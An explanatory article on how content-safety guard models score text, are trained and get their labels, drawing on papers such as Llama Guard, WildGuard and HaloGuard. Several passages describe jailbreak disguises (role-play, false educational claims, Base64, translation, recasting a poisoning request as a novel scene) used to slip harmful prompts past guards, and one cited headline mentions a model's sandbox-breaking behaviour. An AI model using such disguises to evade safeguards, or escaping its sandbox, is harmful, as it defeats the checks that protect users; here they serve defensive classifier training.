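# Training content-safety classifiers and the limits of labelled data

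## What is a content-safety classifier, and how does it reach a verdict?

A content-safety classifier is a program that reads a text and decides whether it breaks a set of rules on harmful content. It performs a kind of text classification, which *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines as assigning predefined labels to a text, such as its topic or sentiment. Website operators used classifiers to find abusive comments well before chatbots became common. Developers now also use them with large language models, the systems that generate the text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to check what users send, what the model writes, or both. A classifier with this job is usually called a guard model. Most guard models are themselves language models that their developers have trained further on examples labelled with the correct answer.

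### One question on its way through the system

A parent clearing out the cupboard under the sink and somebody who means to hurt a flatmate might both type the same question, "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and what happens if you do?"

The question goes first to an input classifier, which applies a harm policy, the written rules and categories that define a violation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first guard model, divides a policy into a taxonomy, which lists the categories, and guidelines, which specify what is allowed in each. Its weapons category covers statements, including instructions, that could help people commit specific crimes with guns, explosives or chemical weapons. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) has a broader category of "dangerous content", for material that harms oneself or others. Neither definition mentions cleaning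 products. Both presumably allow a safety warning and prohibit a plan to poison someone, but somebody has to apply the general rule to the particular sentence. The result is a label, in the simplest case "safe" or "unsafe", and human raters or other models assign such labels to the training examples.

In use, the classifier receives questions without labels. For each question, it computes a score, such as 0.31, which can be read as an estimated probability that the question violates the policy. The operator sets a threshold, and the system flags content that scores above it. If the threshold is 0.5, the verdict for a score of 0.31 is "safe", and the system passes the question to the language model.

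The language model drafts a reply that lists a few combinations to avoid, describes the fumes they give off, and advises opening a window. Before the user sees the reply, an output classifier scores it, with the question as context. Under the policy in *ShieldGemma*, a request can violate the rules by seeking harmful content, even if it contains none, whereas a reply violates them only if it contains harmful content. A request and its reply can therefore receive different verdicts. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is a safe question, but the assistant recommends stealing one from a zoo, which falls under criminal planning.

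The operator decides what happens after content is flagged, and the obvious choice is to block it. When the category is self-harm, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) prefer to point users towards support, as they explain in *Bielik Guard*, which covers a family of classifiers for Polish. A score can also be used without blocking anything. OpenAI's image classifier for child abuse material produces risk scores that help human reviewers decide what to look at first, according to Kumari in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings*.

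### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A classifier can err by flagging acceptable content or by missing a violation. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable content that it flags, and recall is the share of violating content that it flags.

| Prompt | Correct label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steps for making a toxic gas at home to use on a flatmate | unsafe | 0.90 |
| How to kill a mosquito | safe | 0.60 |
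| The gas request again, dressed up as a scene for a novel | unsafe | 0.40 |
| Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | safe | 0.31 |
| How to get limescale off a kettle | safe | 0.05 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches one of the two violations (recall 50%) and wrongly flags one of the three harmless prompts (false positive rate 33%). Lowering the threshold to 0.35 raises recall to 100%, but the classifier still flags the mosquito prompt. Raising it to 0.7 removes the false alarm, but the classifier still misses the novel scene. Both thresholds work better than 0.5 on these five prompts.

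AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how good the scores are before anyone picks a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table has two harmful and three harmless prompts, which make six pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. Moving the threshold changes both error rates but not the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores.

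Because violations are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most flags wrong. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's moderation team found self-harm in only 0.04% of prompts sampled from the company's own traffic. At that rate, a million prompts would include 400 about self-harm. A hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would catch 360 of them but also flag almost 10,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 29 would be right.

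The Polish classifiers show the trade-off. The first version of the smaller Bielik Guard model flagged too much text about crime, so Wróbel and colleagues recalibrated it. Its false positive rate on real user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but recall on a separate set of 520 toxic prompts, nearly all of them about crime, also fell, from 70.2% to 55.7%. AUROC on the toxic prompts slipped too, from 0.974 to 0.959. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the team's claim that the threshold explains the whole difference between the versions can't be quite right as stated. Perhaps the recalibration shifted the crime scores relative to the other categories, which would change an AUROC that pools all categories.

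When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and adds that the classifiers will continue to block some benign uses as a safety margin. Anthropic therefore wouldn't count a blocked harmless biology question inside that margin as a false positive, although it is one under the definition given earlier.

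### Three constructions

Most current guards produce their score by writing a word. Llama Guard receives one input containing the policy, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the required output format. It then writes "safe", or else "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories.

The score comes from the step just before the first word appears. Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every step the model computes a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes the token a likelier continuation. Write u for the logit of "unsafe" and s for the logit of "safe". Exponentiating both and dividing turns them into a probability:

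p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(s))

For the cleaning-products question, suppose u = 1.2 and s = 2.0. Then exp(u) is 3.32, exp(s) is 7.39, and p(unsafe) = 3.32 / 10.71 = 0.31. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, so adding 5 to both would leave it unchanged. It is available as soon as the model computes the first token's logits, before the model finishes writing.

*ShieldGemma* uses "Yes" and "No" as the verdict tokens, asks about one category at a time, and takes the highest probability across categories as the overall score. Its formula has two extra settings:

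p(Yes) = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the log-likelihood of a token, which equals its logit minus a constant that all tokens share. The published results use T = 1 and α = 0, so the constant cancels and the formula reduces to the one above. A larger T or α moves the score closer to 0.5. At T = 2, for example, the 0.31 becomes 0.40.

Because the policy is part of the input, an operator can edit it without retraining the guard. That only helps if the guard follows the edited policy, so in some training examples Inan and colleagues deleted the violated category from the policy and changed the label to "safe".

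An encoder with a classification layer produces scores without writing any text. An encoder is a language model that turns a text into lists of numbers, representing each word using the words both before and after it. The smaller Bielik Guard model uses a Polish encoder that produces 768 numbers. A single added layer maps these to five logits, one per harm category, and the sigmoid function turns each logit z into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). A logit of −0.8 for the crime category gives a probability of 0.31, the same as a gap of −0.8 between "unsafe" and "safe" gave earlier.

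Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLiGuard* that writing out a verdict is a wasteful way to do classification. Their encoder has 0.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), against 7 to 27 billion in the guards they compared it with, and it processed up to 16 times as much text in the same time. Its average F1 score on prompts was 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best of the larger guards. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. GLiGuard also takes label names as part of its input, so a user can choose which of its supported checks to run. It then applies fixed rules to the scores to reach a final verdict. Under one rule, a prompt counts as unsafe if the model assigns it to any harm category, even when the general safety score is low. Zaratiana and colleagues point out that such a rule can't reduce recall, but by the same logic it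 can't reduce the false positive rate either.

The third construction, the probe, needs no separate language model. As a model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on these hidden states while the model stays unchanged. The simplest probe multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and applies the sigmoid. The protected model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

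A probe also has access to the protected model's internal activations, which reflect what that model has computed about the text. A separate guard lacks this access, and the four guards in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) worked from raw text alone. The extra access may not make a probe a better classifier. In *Prefix Probing*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran one such detector, HSF, on eight chat models and got average F1 scores between 73 and 76. Asking the same models whether a prompt was harmful gave scores between 83 and 87. This result doesn't settle what probes can do, because it covers only one detector and comes from a paper that proposes a rival method.

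### How training moves the score

All three constructions can be trained with the cross-entropy loss. For a single example, this is −log p(correct label), where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

In one example, the label is "unsafe" and the model gives p(unsafe) = 0.90, so the loss is −log 0.90 = 0.105. In another, the cleaning-products question, the label is "safe" and the model gives p(unsafe) = 0.31, so p(safe) = 0.69 and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.371. The average loss is 0.238. Training computes how a small change in each parameter would affect this average, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the procedure on further examples.

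Suppose the rater had pictured the poisoner instead of the parent and marked the question "unsafe". The text and the score are unchanged, but the loss is now −log 0.31 = 1.171 and the average rises to 0.638. The next update raises the score for this question instead of lowering it. The push on the logit is also stronger, because it is proportional to the distance between the score and the label, which is now 0.69 instead of 0.31. The formula doesn't take into account how carefully the rater chose the label.

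A label can be a fraction rather than a yes or no. Wróbel and colleagues trained on the proportion of annotators who placed a text in a category, so a text that 66% of them considered hateful has a target of 0.66.

The classifiers differ in which parameters training changes. Training Llama Guard adjusted a language model with 7 billion parameters. Training a probe adjusts only the probe's weights and constant, so it can use only distinctions that the underlying model already computes.

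### History and current guard models

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier also had a classification layer, but on top of a GPT model, which reads text from left to right, rather than an encoder. Markov and colleagues trained it to predict eight categories of sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing content. In December 2023, Llama Guard instead used an instruction-following language model with the policy in its input. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, June 2024) introduced 92,000 labelled examples and a guard that separately judged whether the prompt was harmful, whether the response was harmful, and whether the response was a refusal. Rao, Han and colleagues put particular effort into jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. ShieldGemma followed a month later in three sizes and gave a probability for each type of harm, whereas some earlier guards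 gave only a yes or no.

Most guards in late 2026 still follow the Llama Guard pattern. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) puts current guards at 1 to 9 billion parameters, though several fall outside that range. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests guards including Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard v3, alongside commercial services from Microsoft and Lakera and general chat models instructed to act as classifiers. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in sizes down to 0.6 billion parameters and has a third verdict, "controversial", for content on which policies differ. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3Guard that scores a reply token by token while the chat model is still writing it. The same paper covers gpt-oss-safeguard, an open guard OpenAI released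 in October 2025, which reasons from whatever policy the operator supplies before it labels the text.

YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 guard also from Alibaba, likewise centres on reasoning, according to *TRACE* (2026). *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard that checks only prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which is built on a diffusion language model, and reports an overall F1 of 84.91 for it, compared with 84.83 for WildGuard, which was by then more than two years old. Guards with similar overall scores can still differ widely in how often they flag harmless prompts. On harmless prompts that contain alarming words (the mosquito question is one of the paper's examples), WildGuard had a false positive rate of 23%, compared with about 7% for Llama Guard 4.

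Of the frontier developers, Anthropic gives the most explicit account of classifiers in its own products. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research tasks. When they block a request, an older Claude model answers instead. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocking fewer requests can reduce recall, which a count of blocks doesn't measure. For recall, there is only Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards are as robust as before. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), also from November, has a section on safeguards that includes threat modelling. Google and Meta publish guard models for others to run, but these don't show what protects the companies' own assistants.

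### A guard is separate from the model's own refusals

Developers can also train a chat model to refuse certain requests itself, without a classifier. This is called refusal training, and it changes the chat model's own parameters. A guard is a separate classifier with its own parameters, policy and threshold, so an operator can replace it or switch it off without changing the chat model.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Mythos is available only to organisations that apply. When Mythos gives a penetration tester an answer that Fable would have blocked, the difference lies in the safeguards around the model. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI changed the models themselves. It adjusted their refusal boundaries after finding that their resistance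 to jailbreaks had got worse, according to a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Refusal is also different from harmlessness. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A response that explains the command is harmless, and so is one that declines because the model mistook the question for a threat. A classifier for harmful responses would label both harmless, which is why WildGuard classifies refusal separately.

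Yang and colleagues turned a chat model's leaning towards refusal into a score. Their method measures how probable the model finds typical opening words of a refusal after a given prompt, subtracts the same measure for openings that agree to help, and compares the difference with a threshold. Despite its name, it trains no probe. On the chat model Qwen2.5-7B, this worked about as well as asking the model directly whether the prompt was harmful (F1 of 83.4 against 83.2). On Qwen3-32B, it did clearly worse (78.6 against 85.9). Some of that gap may come from the choice of opening words, but a model's leaning towards refusal can still be a poor guide to how it answers when asked directly about harm.

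Much of the research on what models represent internally uses chat models and examines whether they refuse or comply. The corresponding behaviour in a guard model is its verdict. A finding about one kind of model should be tested on the other before it is assumed to hold there.

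## Where do the training labels come from?

A training label records a judgement about whether a text breaks the harm policy. Developers get these judgements in three main ways. They ask people to label texts, have a language model label existing texts, or have a model write new texts to match the policy. Large datasets often combine these methods.

### Human annotators

The labels behind Bielik Guard came from volunteers. Wróbel and colleagues gathered 6,885 Polish texts, partly from anonymised prompts to Polish language models and partly from social media. More than 1,500 people rated them in a short online survey, which assigned texts at random and showed each volunteer a running count of texts finished. The counter seems to have worked, since 25,000 ratings arrived in the first week and the total eventually passed 60,000. (The paper gives an average of seven or eight ratings per text,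 but 60,000 ratings over 6,885 texts is nearly nine. Perhaps some ratings belonged to duplicates that the team later removed.)

Volunteers could place a text in any of five categories: hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. The team left out disinformation, jailbreaks and copyright violations, partly because judging them takes outside facts or more context than a snippet contains.

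Even with so many volunteers, some categories stayed small. Only 311 texts reached the 60% agreement the team required to count a text as crime in its tests. The team trained on a third of the data for its main evaluation, so the training set would have included about 100 of those texts to cover drug production, fraud and every other offence. More examples don't guarantee better results, since hate had the most texts of any harm category (988) but the lowest F1 score.

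### Language models as annotators

A language model can label text much faster than volunteers can, and Zaratiana and colleagues used one to add detail to an existing dataset. They trained GLiGuard on the training portion of WildGuard's 92,000 examples, whose labels they describe as human-annotated. Those labels covered safety and refusal, but not the kind of harm. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each unsafe text with its existing label and asked for one of 14 harm categories, such as violence or privacy violation. For unsafe prompts, they also asked for one of 11 jailbreak strategies, such as role-play. Texts labelled "safe" automatically went into a "benign" category without being processed by GPT-4.1.

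This saves money, but it gives GPT-4.1 no real chance to correct the original labels. Suppose an annotator had marked "How to kill a mosquito" as unsafe. GPT-4.1 would receive the question, the word "unsafe" and a request to name the harm, and would probably answer "violence". Or suppose an annotator had marked the toxic gas request, written as a scene for a novel, as safe. The dataset would then also record a benign harm category and a benign jailbreak strategy, so one wrong label would become three. Some of these errors can affect GLiGuard's verdict, because its final rule uses the predicted harm category.

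GLiGuard can assign several harm categories to one text, but GPT-4.1 gave each training text only one. If a text involves both fraud and a privacy violation but is labelled only as fraud, training penalises the model for also identifying the privacy violation.

In *CHILLGuard*, which introduces a guard for Chinese, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used models to decide the safety labels. Four language models from Chinese organisations voted on whether each text was safe, and a fifth, DeepSeek-V3.2, broke ties. The training set has 405,007 examples, but the team's own collecting and rewriting produced only about 172,500 texts, including those in the test set. Most of the training examples must therefore have come, already labelled, from the Chinese parts of two existing multilingual datasets, although the team describes that material as relabelled.

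### From written rules to generated examples

With synthetic data, the label comes before the text. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) established the current version of this method. Its new contribution was to generate a classifier's training data from one document that set out both what to block and what to allow. Synthetic training data already existed, and Anthropic had used written principles to train chat models in 2022.

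That document is the constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives help with college chemistry homework as an example of what the rules permit, even though the classifiers exist largely to block help with chemical and other weapons.

A language model then writes many prompts and replies for the categories in the constitution. An ordinary chat model might refuse to write the harmful ones. The blogger avni510 (2025) says that Anthropic used a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to be harmless, in *Constitutional Classifiers*.

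To add variety, models then paraphrase the examples and translate them into other languages, and an automated system builds new attacks from known jailbreak techniques. A plain request for help poisoning a flatmate with fumes might become a question in French and then a scene for a novel, while keeping the label "harmful" throughout.

Finally, Anthropic trains one classifier for inputs and another for outputs on the resulting data. To reduce false positives, it also trains both on a fixed set of harmless queries from a contractor, according to *Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the work.

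The method makes a policy easy to change. In a passage that the blogger Willison quotes, the researchers point out that they can respond to a new threat by updating the constitution. They then need new examples, but they don't need to recruit another round of volunteers.

These labels can be wrong because they record the category the generator was asked for, and the text it produces may not fit that category. Yu and colleagues held their vote partly for this reason.

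### HaloGuard's constitution

*HaloGuard 1.0*, a July 2026 technical report on a guard that checks only prompts, applies Anthropic's method to a much wider range of harms. The guard's developer, Astroware AI, released the model for anyone to run, which Anthropic hasn't done with its classifiers.

HaloGuard's constitution has 46 policies, of which 29 concern harms, from chemical weapons to copyright infringement, and 17 cover ordinary subjects such as programming, health and daily life. The policies divide into 490 categories and then 2,940 subcategories, and the pipeline generates text for each subcategory separately. A model asked for examples of "violence" tends to produce the same few obvious ones. A harmless counterpart is also hard to define for violence in general, but much easier for something as narrow as choosing an accelerant for arson.

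The constitution's entry on accelerants lists words that appear in both harmful and harmless requests, including "accelerant" and "ignition point". It names the legitimate uses that a guard is most likely to confuse with arson, such as fire investigation and lighting a campfire. It also specifies three ways of asking (directly, in role-play or as a hypothetical), three levels of detail and three formats, which combine into 27 versions of the request.

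Synthetic prompts tend to be too tidy, and a guard might learn to recognise the tidiness, so the generator imitates the length and tone of real prompts from datasets such as WildGuard and ToxicChat. In a single step, it writes a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart in the same style. Later steps disguise some prompts with role-play, claims of authority or encodings such as Base64, and translate the basic pairs into 46 languages. Another language model checks the records against the constitution and rewrites any that no longer match it.

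The finished dataset contains 1,259,451 records:

| Type of prompt | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless, but close to a policy boundary | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Harmless and ordinary | 216,137 | 17.2% |

The total overstates the dataset's variety, because 779,141 of the records are non-English, mostly translations of the English ones. A prompt, its twin, their disguised versions and all their translations go into the same set, either the training set or one of the two held back for evaluation. Otherwise a guard could train on a harmful prompt and then be tested on its twin, and its score would partly measure whether it recognised the topic.

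### A counterfactual pair

The twins are what the report calls paired counterfactuals. Here is an invented pair:

- Unsafe: "Which cleaning products can I mix so that the fumes make my flatmate ill?"
- Safe: "Which cleaning products should I never mix, in case the fumes make my flatmate ill?"

The pair breaks a shortcut based on the word "fumes". Suppose nine of the ten training prompts containing that word are unsafe. A guard can then do well by treating the word as a sign of danger. If it gives all ten a p(unsafe) of 0.9, its average loss is 0.325, less than half the 0.693 it would get by answering 0.5 every time.

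Adding a harmless twin for each of the nine unsafe prompts gives 19 prompts with "fumes", of which nine are unsafe. If the guard uses only that word, its best prediction is a p(unsafe) of 9/19, or 0.47, which gives an average loss of 0.692. The word is now almost useless for telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, so the guard can lower its loss only by using something else in the sentence.

Ideally, the guard would learn to tell the two prompts apart by the user's intent, but it can learn from any other difference between them. In the invented pair, only the safe prompt contains "never". A guard that learned to treat "never" as a sign of safety would miss "How do I make my flatmate ill and never get caught?" *HaloGuard 1.0* describes its pairs as holding topic and surface fixed and varying only intent, but this can't be literally true. The guard receives only the text, so some of the words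 have to change for the intent to change.

One such cue could be a scholarly tone. Each harmless twin in HaloGuard's data has one of nine legitimate purposes: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy, clinical or forensic, detection or enforcement, and etymological. A guard might learn to treat anything that resembles research as safe. To prevent this, the pipeline applies the same disguises, including false claims of an educational purpose, to both sides of a pair. None of the nine purposes obviously covers household questions, such as those of a parent clearing out the cupboard under the sink. Other data near the policy boundary cover practical safety, but the twins favour scholarly and official purposes.

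The report doesn't show how much the pairs help, because it has no ablation comparing the same model trained with and without them. It reports a higher average score for HaloGuard than for other guards, but those guards also differ in their base models, policies and other training data. The report cites earlier work on tasks such as sentiment analysis, where classifiers trained on the original texts failed on edited versions with the opposite label, and vice versa. This supports training on both versions, but it doesn't measure the benefit for a safety classifier.

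A mistake during HaloGuard's development comes closer to testing the principle. In an early design, the team translated only the harmful prompts, and the guard learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm. It gave extremely high unsafe scores even to the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The team then translated both the harmful and the harmless prompt in each pair. This reduced the problem, but the smaller of the two released models still flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, such as Hindi and Tamil.

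The report attributes this to a shortage of harmful examples in those languages, but its figures don't fit that explanation. Harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, yet the false positive rate for the latter group was 22.5%. Something else must account for at least part of the difference, perhaps translation quality or the base model's weaker grasp of those languages.

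### Two kinds of false positive

HaloGuard's harmless data come in two types because *HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two ways of wrongly flagging a prompt. A boundary false positive is a harmless prompt that is close to a prohibited one, such as a question about how investigators detect accelerants after a fire. A baseline false positive comes from ordinary traffic, such as a request for a soup recipe that a guard might flag because the user typed it in angry capitals.

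The 602,769 harmless prompts near a policy boundary, including the twins, address boundary errors. Each harmful policy lists the legitimate uses close to it. For chemical weapons, these include treaties, laboratory safety and decontamination, and for self-harm, asking for support and planning recovery. The 216,137 ordinary prompts address baseline errors by giving the guard examples of everyday requests.

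It makes sense to separate harmless examples about everyday topics from harmless examples about sensitive ones. Thousands of soup recipes won't teach a classifier why a question about a chemical weapons treaty is acceptable. If nearly all the harmless examples concern weapons, drugs or suicide, the classifier learns little about everyday requests such as recipes.

But the division isn't clean. The ordinary prompts are not a random sample of what people ask, because the team deliberately included harmless ones that resemble jailbreaks, such as innocent role-play. The definitions also overlap. The report lists alarming words used in an innocent sense as a possible cause of baseline false positives, yet it puts the phrase "kill it in the market" in the boundary data for violence. It gives no separate error rate for each kind, so it doesn't show whether either remedy worked.

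### Cleaning 1.9 million old labels

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) at Ant Group in China took the opposite approach in *DT-Guard* and tried to repair the labels on existing text. They collected 1,918,565 samples from existing safety datasets, about half of them prompts and half responses. The datasets used different categories and standards, so "safe" in one didn't necessarily mean the same as "safe" in another.

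To label every sample by the same standard, the team used a language model called GLM-5.1. The model wrote out its reasoning and then labelled the sample's intent, category of harm and safety. The intent label can be normal, risky or attack. These values are defined in ways that largely repeat the safety label, except that "attack" marks the use of a jailbreak. Adding the intent label to the training data raised the average F1 score only from 0.851 to 0.856.

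The team then compared the new safety label with the old one. If they differed, GLM-5.1 judged the sample three more times. For a sample with the old label "unsafe", the procedure could go like this:

| New label | Three further votes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| unsafe | none | Kept as unsafe, with no further check |
| safe | safe, safe, safe | Experts check it. If they agree, it becomes safe. If they don't, the team removes it |
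| safe | safe, safe, unsafe | Relabelled "Borderline" |

This left 1,121,574 samples, or 58% of the original collection. The team then cut these to 811,897 to reach a ratio of roughly 5.5 safe samples to 4 unsafe and 0.5 borderline. The final corpus contains 450,000 safe, 317,134 unsafe and 44,763 borderline samples. Because the team fixed the proportions in advance, the borderline share of 5.5% doesn't measure how often the votes were split.

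The cleaning removed 796,991 samples, and the paper doesn't break that number down. The procedure it describes removes a sample only when experts reject a unanimous new label. Experts can hardly have rejected nearly 800,000 samples one by one, so the team must have applied other filters, perhaps for duplicates or malformed outputs.

It seems strange that the team discarded the samples that experts rejected. In these cases, GLM-5.1 gave the same answer every time and a human specialist disagreed. Unless the text was unusable, the expert had found a consistent mistake by the model. With a corrected label, the sample could have taught a guard to avoid that mistake.

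The "Borderline" label is meant for ambiguous content, but it is applied when GLM-5.1's own votes disagree. A threat in unfamiliar slang might split the model's votes even if it is clear to anyone who uses the slang. Bielik Guard's fractional labels, by contrast, record disagreement among people.

Liu and colleagues don't test whether the cleaning helped. They compare several ways of training on the corpus with its new labels, but never train on the original ones.

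### How a model's mistakes become labels

The largest gap in DT-Guard's procedure is in the first row of the table, where nobody checks the labels if the old and new ones agree. Skipping this check is reasonable if the two sources make unrelated mistakes. Suppose that, in 1,000 samples, 100 old labels are wrong and GLM-5.1 mislabels 100. If the mistakes are independent, both labels are wrong on about 10 samples. The labels agree on 820 samples in total, so only 1.2% of the unchecked labels are wrong.

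Suppose instead that half of the mistakes coincide. Both labels are then wrong on 50 samples and right on 850, so 5.6% of the labels that go unchecked because the two sources agree are wrong. This much overlap is plausible if another language model produced the old labels, or if both sources are influenced by the same alarming words. The three further votes can't catch these shared mistakes, because they happen only when the labels differ. Even when the votes do happen, they all come from GLM-5.1. They can reveal that the model is uncertain, but if it misclassifies a particular kind of text every time, all its votes will agree on the wrong label.

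Using different models, as Yu and colleagues did, should help more. If their four voters and the tie-breaker each independently mislabelled 10% of texts, the final label would be wrong less than 1% of the time. If all five mislabelled the same texts, it would be wrong 10% of the time, as with a single model. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, since language models often learn from similar text.

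Some errors come from a model's safety training. When the HaloGuard team asked models to translate harmful prompts, some refused, and the refusal could end up in the dataset as if it were the translated prompt. The team discovered this when a refusal in Swahili got past a filter that looked for English phrases and was labelled "harmless". It then built a detector that compares each translation with 16 typical refusals in several languages and drops close matches.

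Dropping the refusals also leaves out the harmful examples that the model declined to translate. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that refusals typically removed between 5% and 20% of the harmful prompts in a language, and more in languages with little training data. The missing prompts are unlikely to be random. A translating model presumably refuses the most blatant requests more often than the subtle ones, so its refusals affect which harms the guard learns about.

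Models that check other models' work can also fail. The HaloGuard team used a language model to check that each harmful prompt kept its intent in translation. In a trial with Amharic, the checker rejected 29 of 30 translations, although manual review found them accurate. The team switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba but kept the filters for refusals and repetitive text. Neither filter can detect a fluent translation that makes a harmful request harmless. Such a translation would stay in the data with the wrong label, "harmful".

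## Which errors do more labels correct, and which need preference pairs?

More labelled examples usually improve a guard model, but each extra thousand tends to help less than the one before. Eventually a developer gains more by collecting different examples, moving the threshold or changing how the model trains. One change to training is to use preference pairs, each with two outputs for the same input and a mark showing which is better.

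### How far more labels go

Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained an encoder with 180 million parameters on WildGuard's examples and concluded that it reached a plateau at around 2,000 labels. Their results for prompts look less flat than that:

| Labelled prompts | F1, labels only | F1, best method that also uses unlabelled prompts |
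|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.748 | 0.795 |
| 2,000 | 0.828 | 0.856 |
| 77,013 | 0.870 | none left to use |

With labels alone, F1 rises by 8 points between 200 and 2,000 labels, or 2.4 points per doubling. Between 2,000 and 77,013 it rises by another 4.2 points, or 0.8 per doubling. That is a slowdown, but not a plateau. (The team also tried 20,000 labels and saw no significant improvement, but it doesn't give the score.)

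The plateau fits the right-hand column better. Dinută and colleagues used semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. In FixMatch, the simplest of the three methods they tried, the classifier scores a lightly altered version of an unlabelled prompt. If the classifier is confident enough, its prediction becomes the label for a more heavily altered version. To make the alterations, they had language models replace harmful phrases with others that kept the malicious intent.

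With 2,000 labels and some 75,000 unlabelled prompts, the best method came within 1.4 points of training on the fully labelled set. It needed fewer labels but still relied on the prompts, which all came from WildGuard. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the same method scored 0.585, well below the 0.659 from training on the 2,000 labels alone.

The most detailed curve comes from Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. It concerns probes rather than fine-tuned guards. They trained probes on 20 language models, with between 32 and a million labels, for six tasks that included spotting harmful requests and policy violations. They define error as 1 − AUROC, so chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 0. Their formula is

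E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N), with E(N) = A × N^(−α)

N is the size of the model in billions of parameters and D is the number of labels. E(N) is a floor, the error that remains however many labels the probe gets. The rest of the formula is the distance still to go, which shrinks as D grows. On a task of telling true statements from false ones, the fit for the Qwen2.5 models gives A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. Those values predict these errors:

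| Labels | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.324 | 0.185 |
| 10,000 | 0.144 | 0.076 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 | 0.060 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.098 | 0.059 |

For the smaller model, the last 900,000 labels reduce the error by about 0.005. The larger model does better with 10,000 labels than the smaller one would with any number. The formula is only approximate, and its predictions differ from the measured errors by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most. A formula of the same form fits the harm tasks with different constants.

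Fine-tuning changes what the model computes, so a guard's errors could continue to fall where a probe's would stop.

A curve can also flatten because the test is too easy. On several public safety datasets, Wu and Wei found that a probe was already close to perfect after 32 labels, and they attribute such early ceilings to words that give the label away. They therefore built pairs that differ in only a few words. One asks which printer turns out "passable twenty pound notes at home", and its harmless twin asks about stage money. They also tracked words that kept turning up on one side, such as "never", and had later pairs use them on the other. (The invented pair about cleaning products would have failed this check.)

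Curves for fine-tuned guards are harder to interpret. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard of the same name that writes out its reasoning before its verdict. In one table, the largest model's F1 on prompts rises from 77.83 to 80.35 as the training set grows from 100,358 to 127,544 examples. But each smaller training set is the full set with one of its four source datasets removed. Removing the 27,186 examples from BeaverTails lowered F1 by 2.5 points, while removing the 10,798 from Aegis lowered it by 0.1. The gain may therefore reflect what BeaverTails contains more than the number of examples.

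*ForeSight* (2026) retrained several detectors on a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the same data. Latent Guard's score rose from 62.81 to 68.82 and was still improving when it reached the full dataset. A RoBERTa encoder scored exactly 49.84 all four times, which suggests that it gave every text the same verdict rather than that it had reached a plateau.

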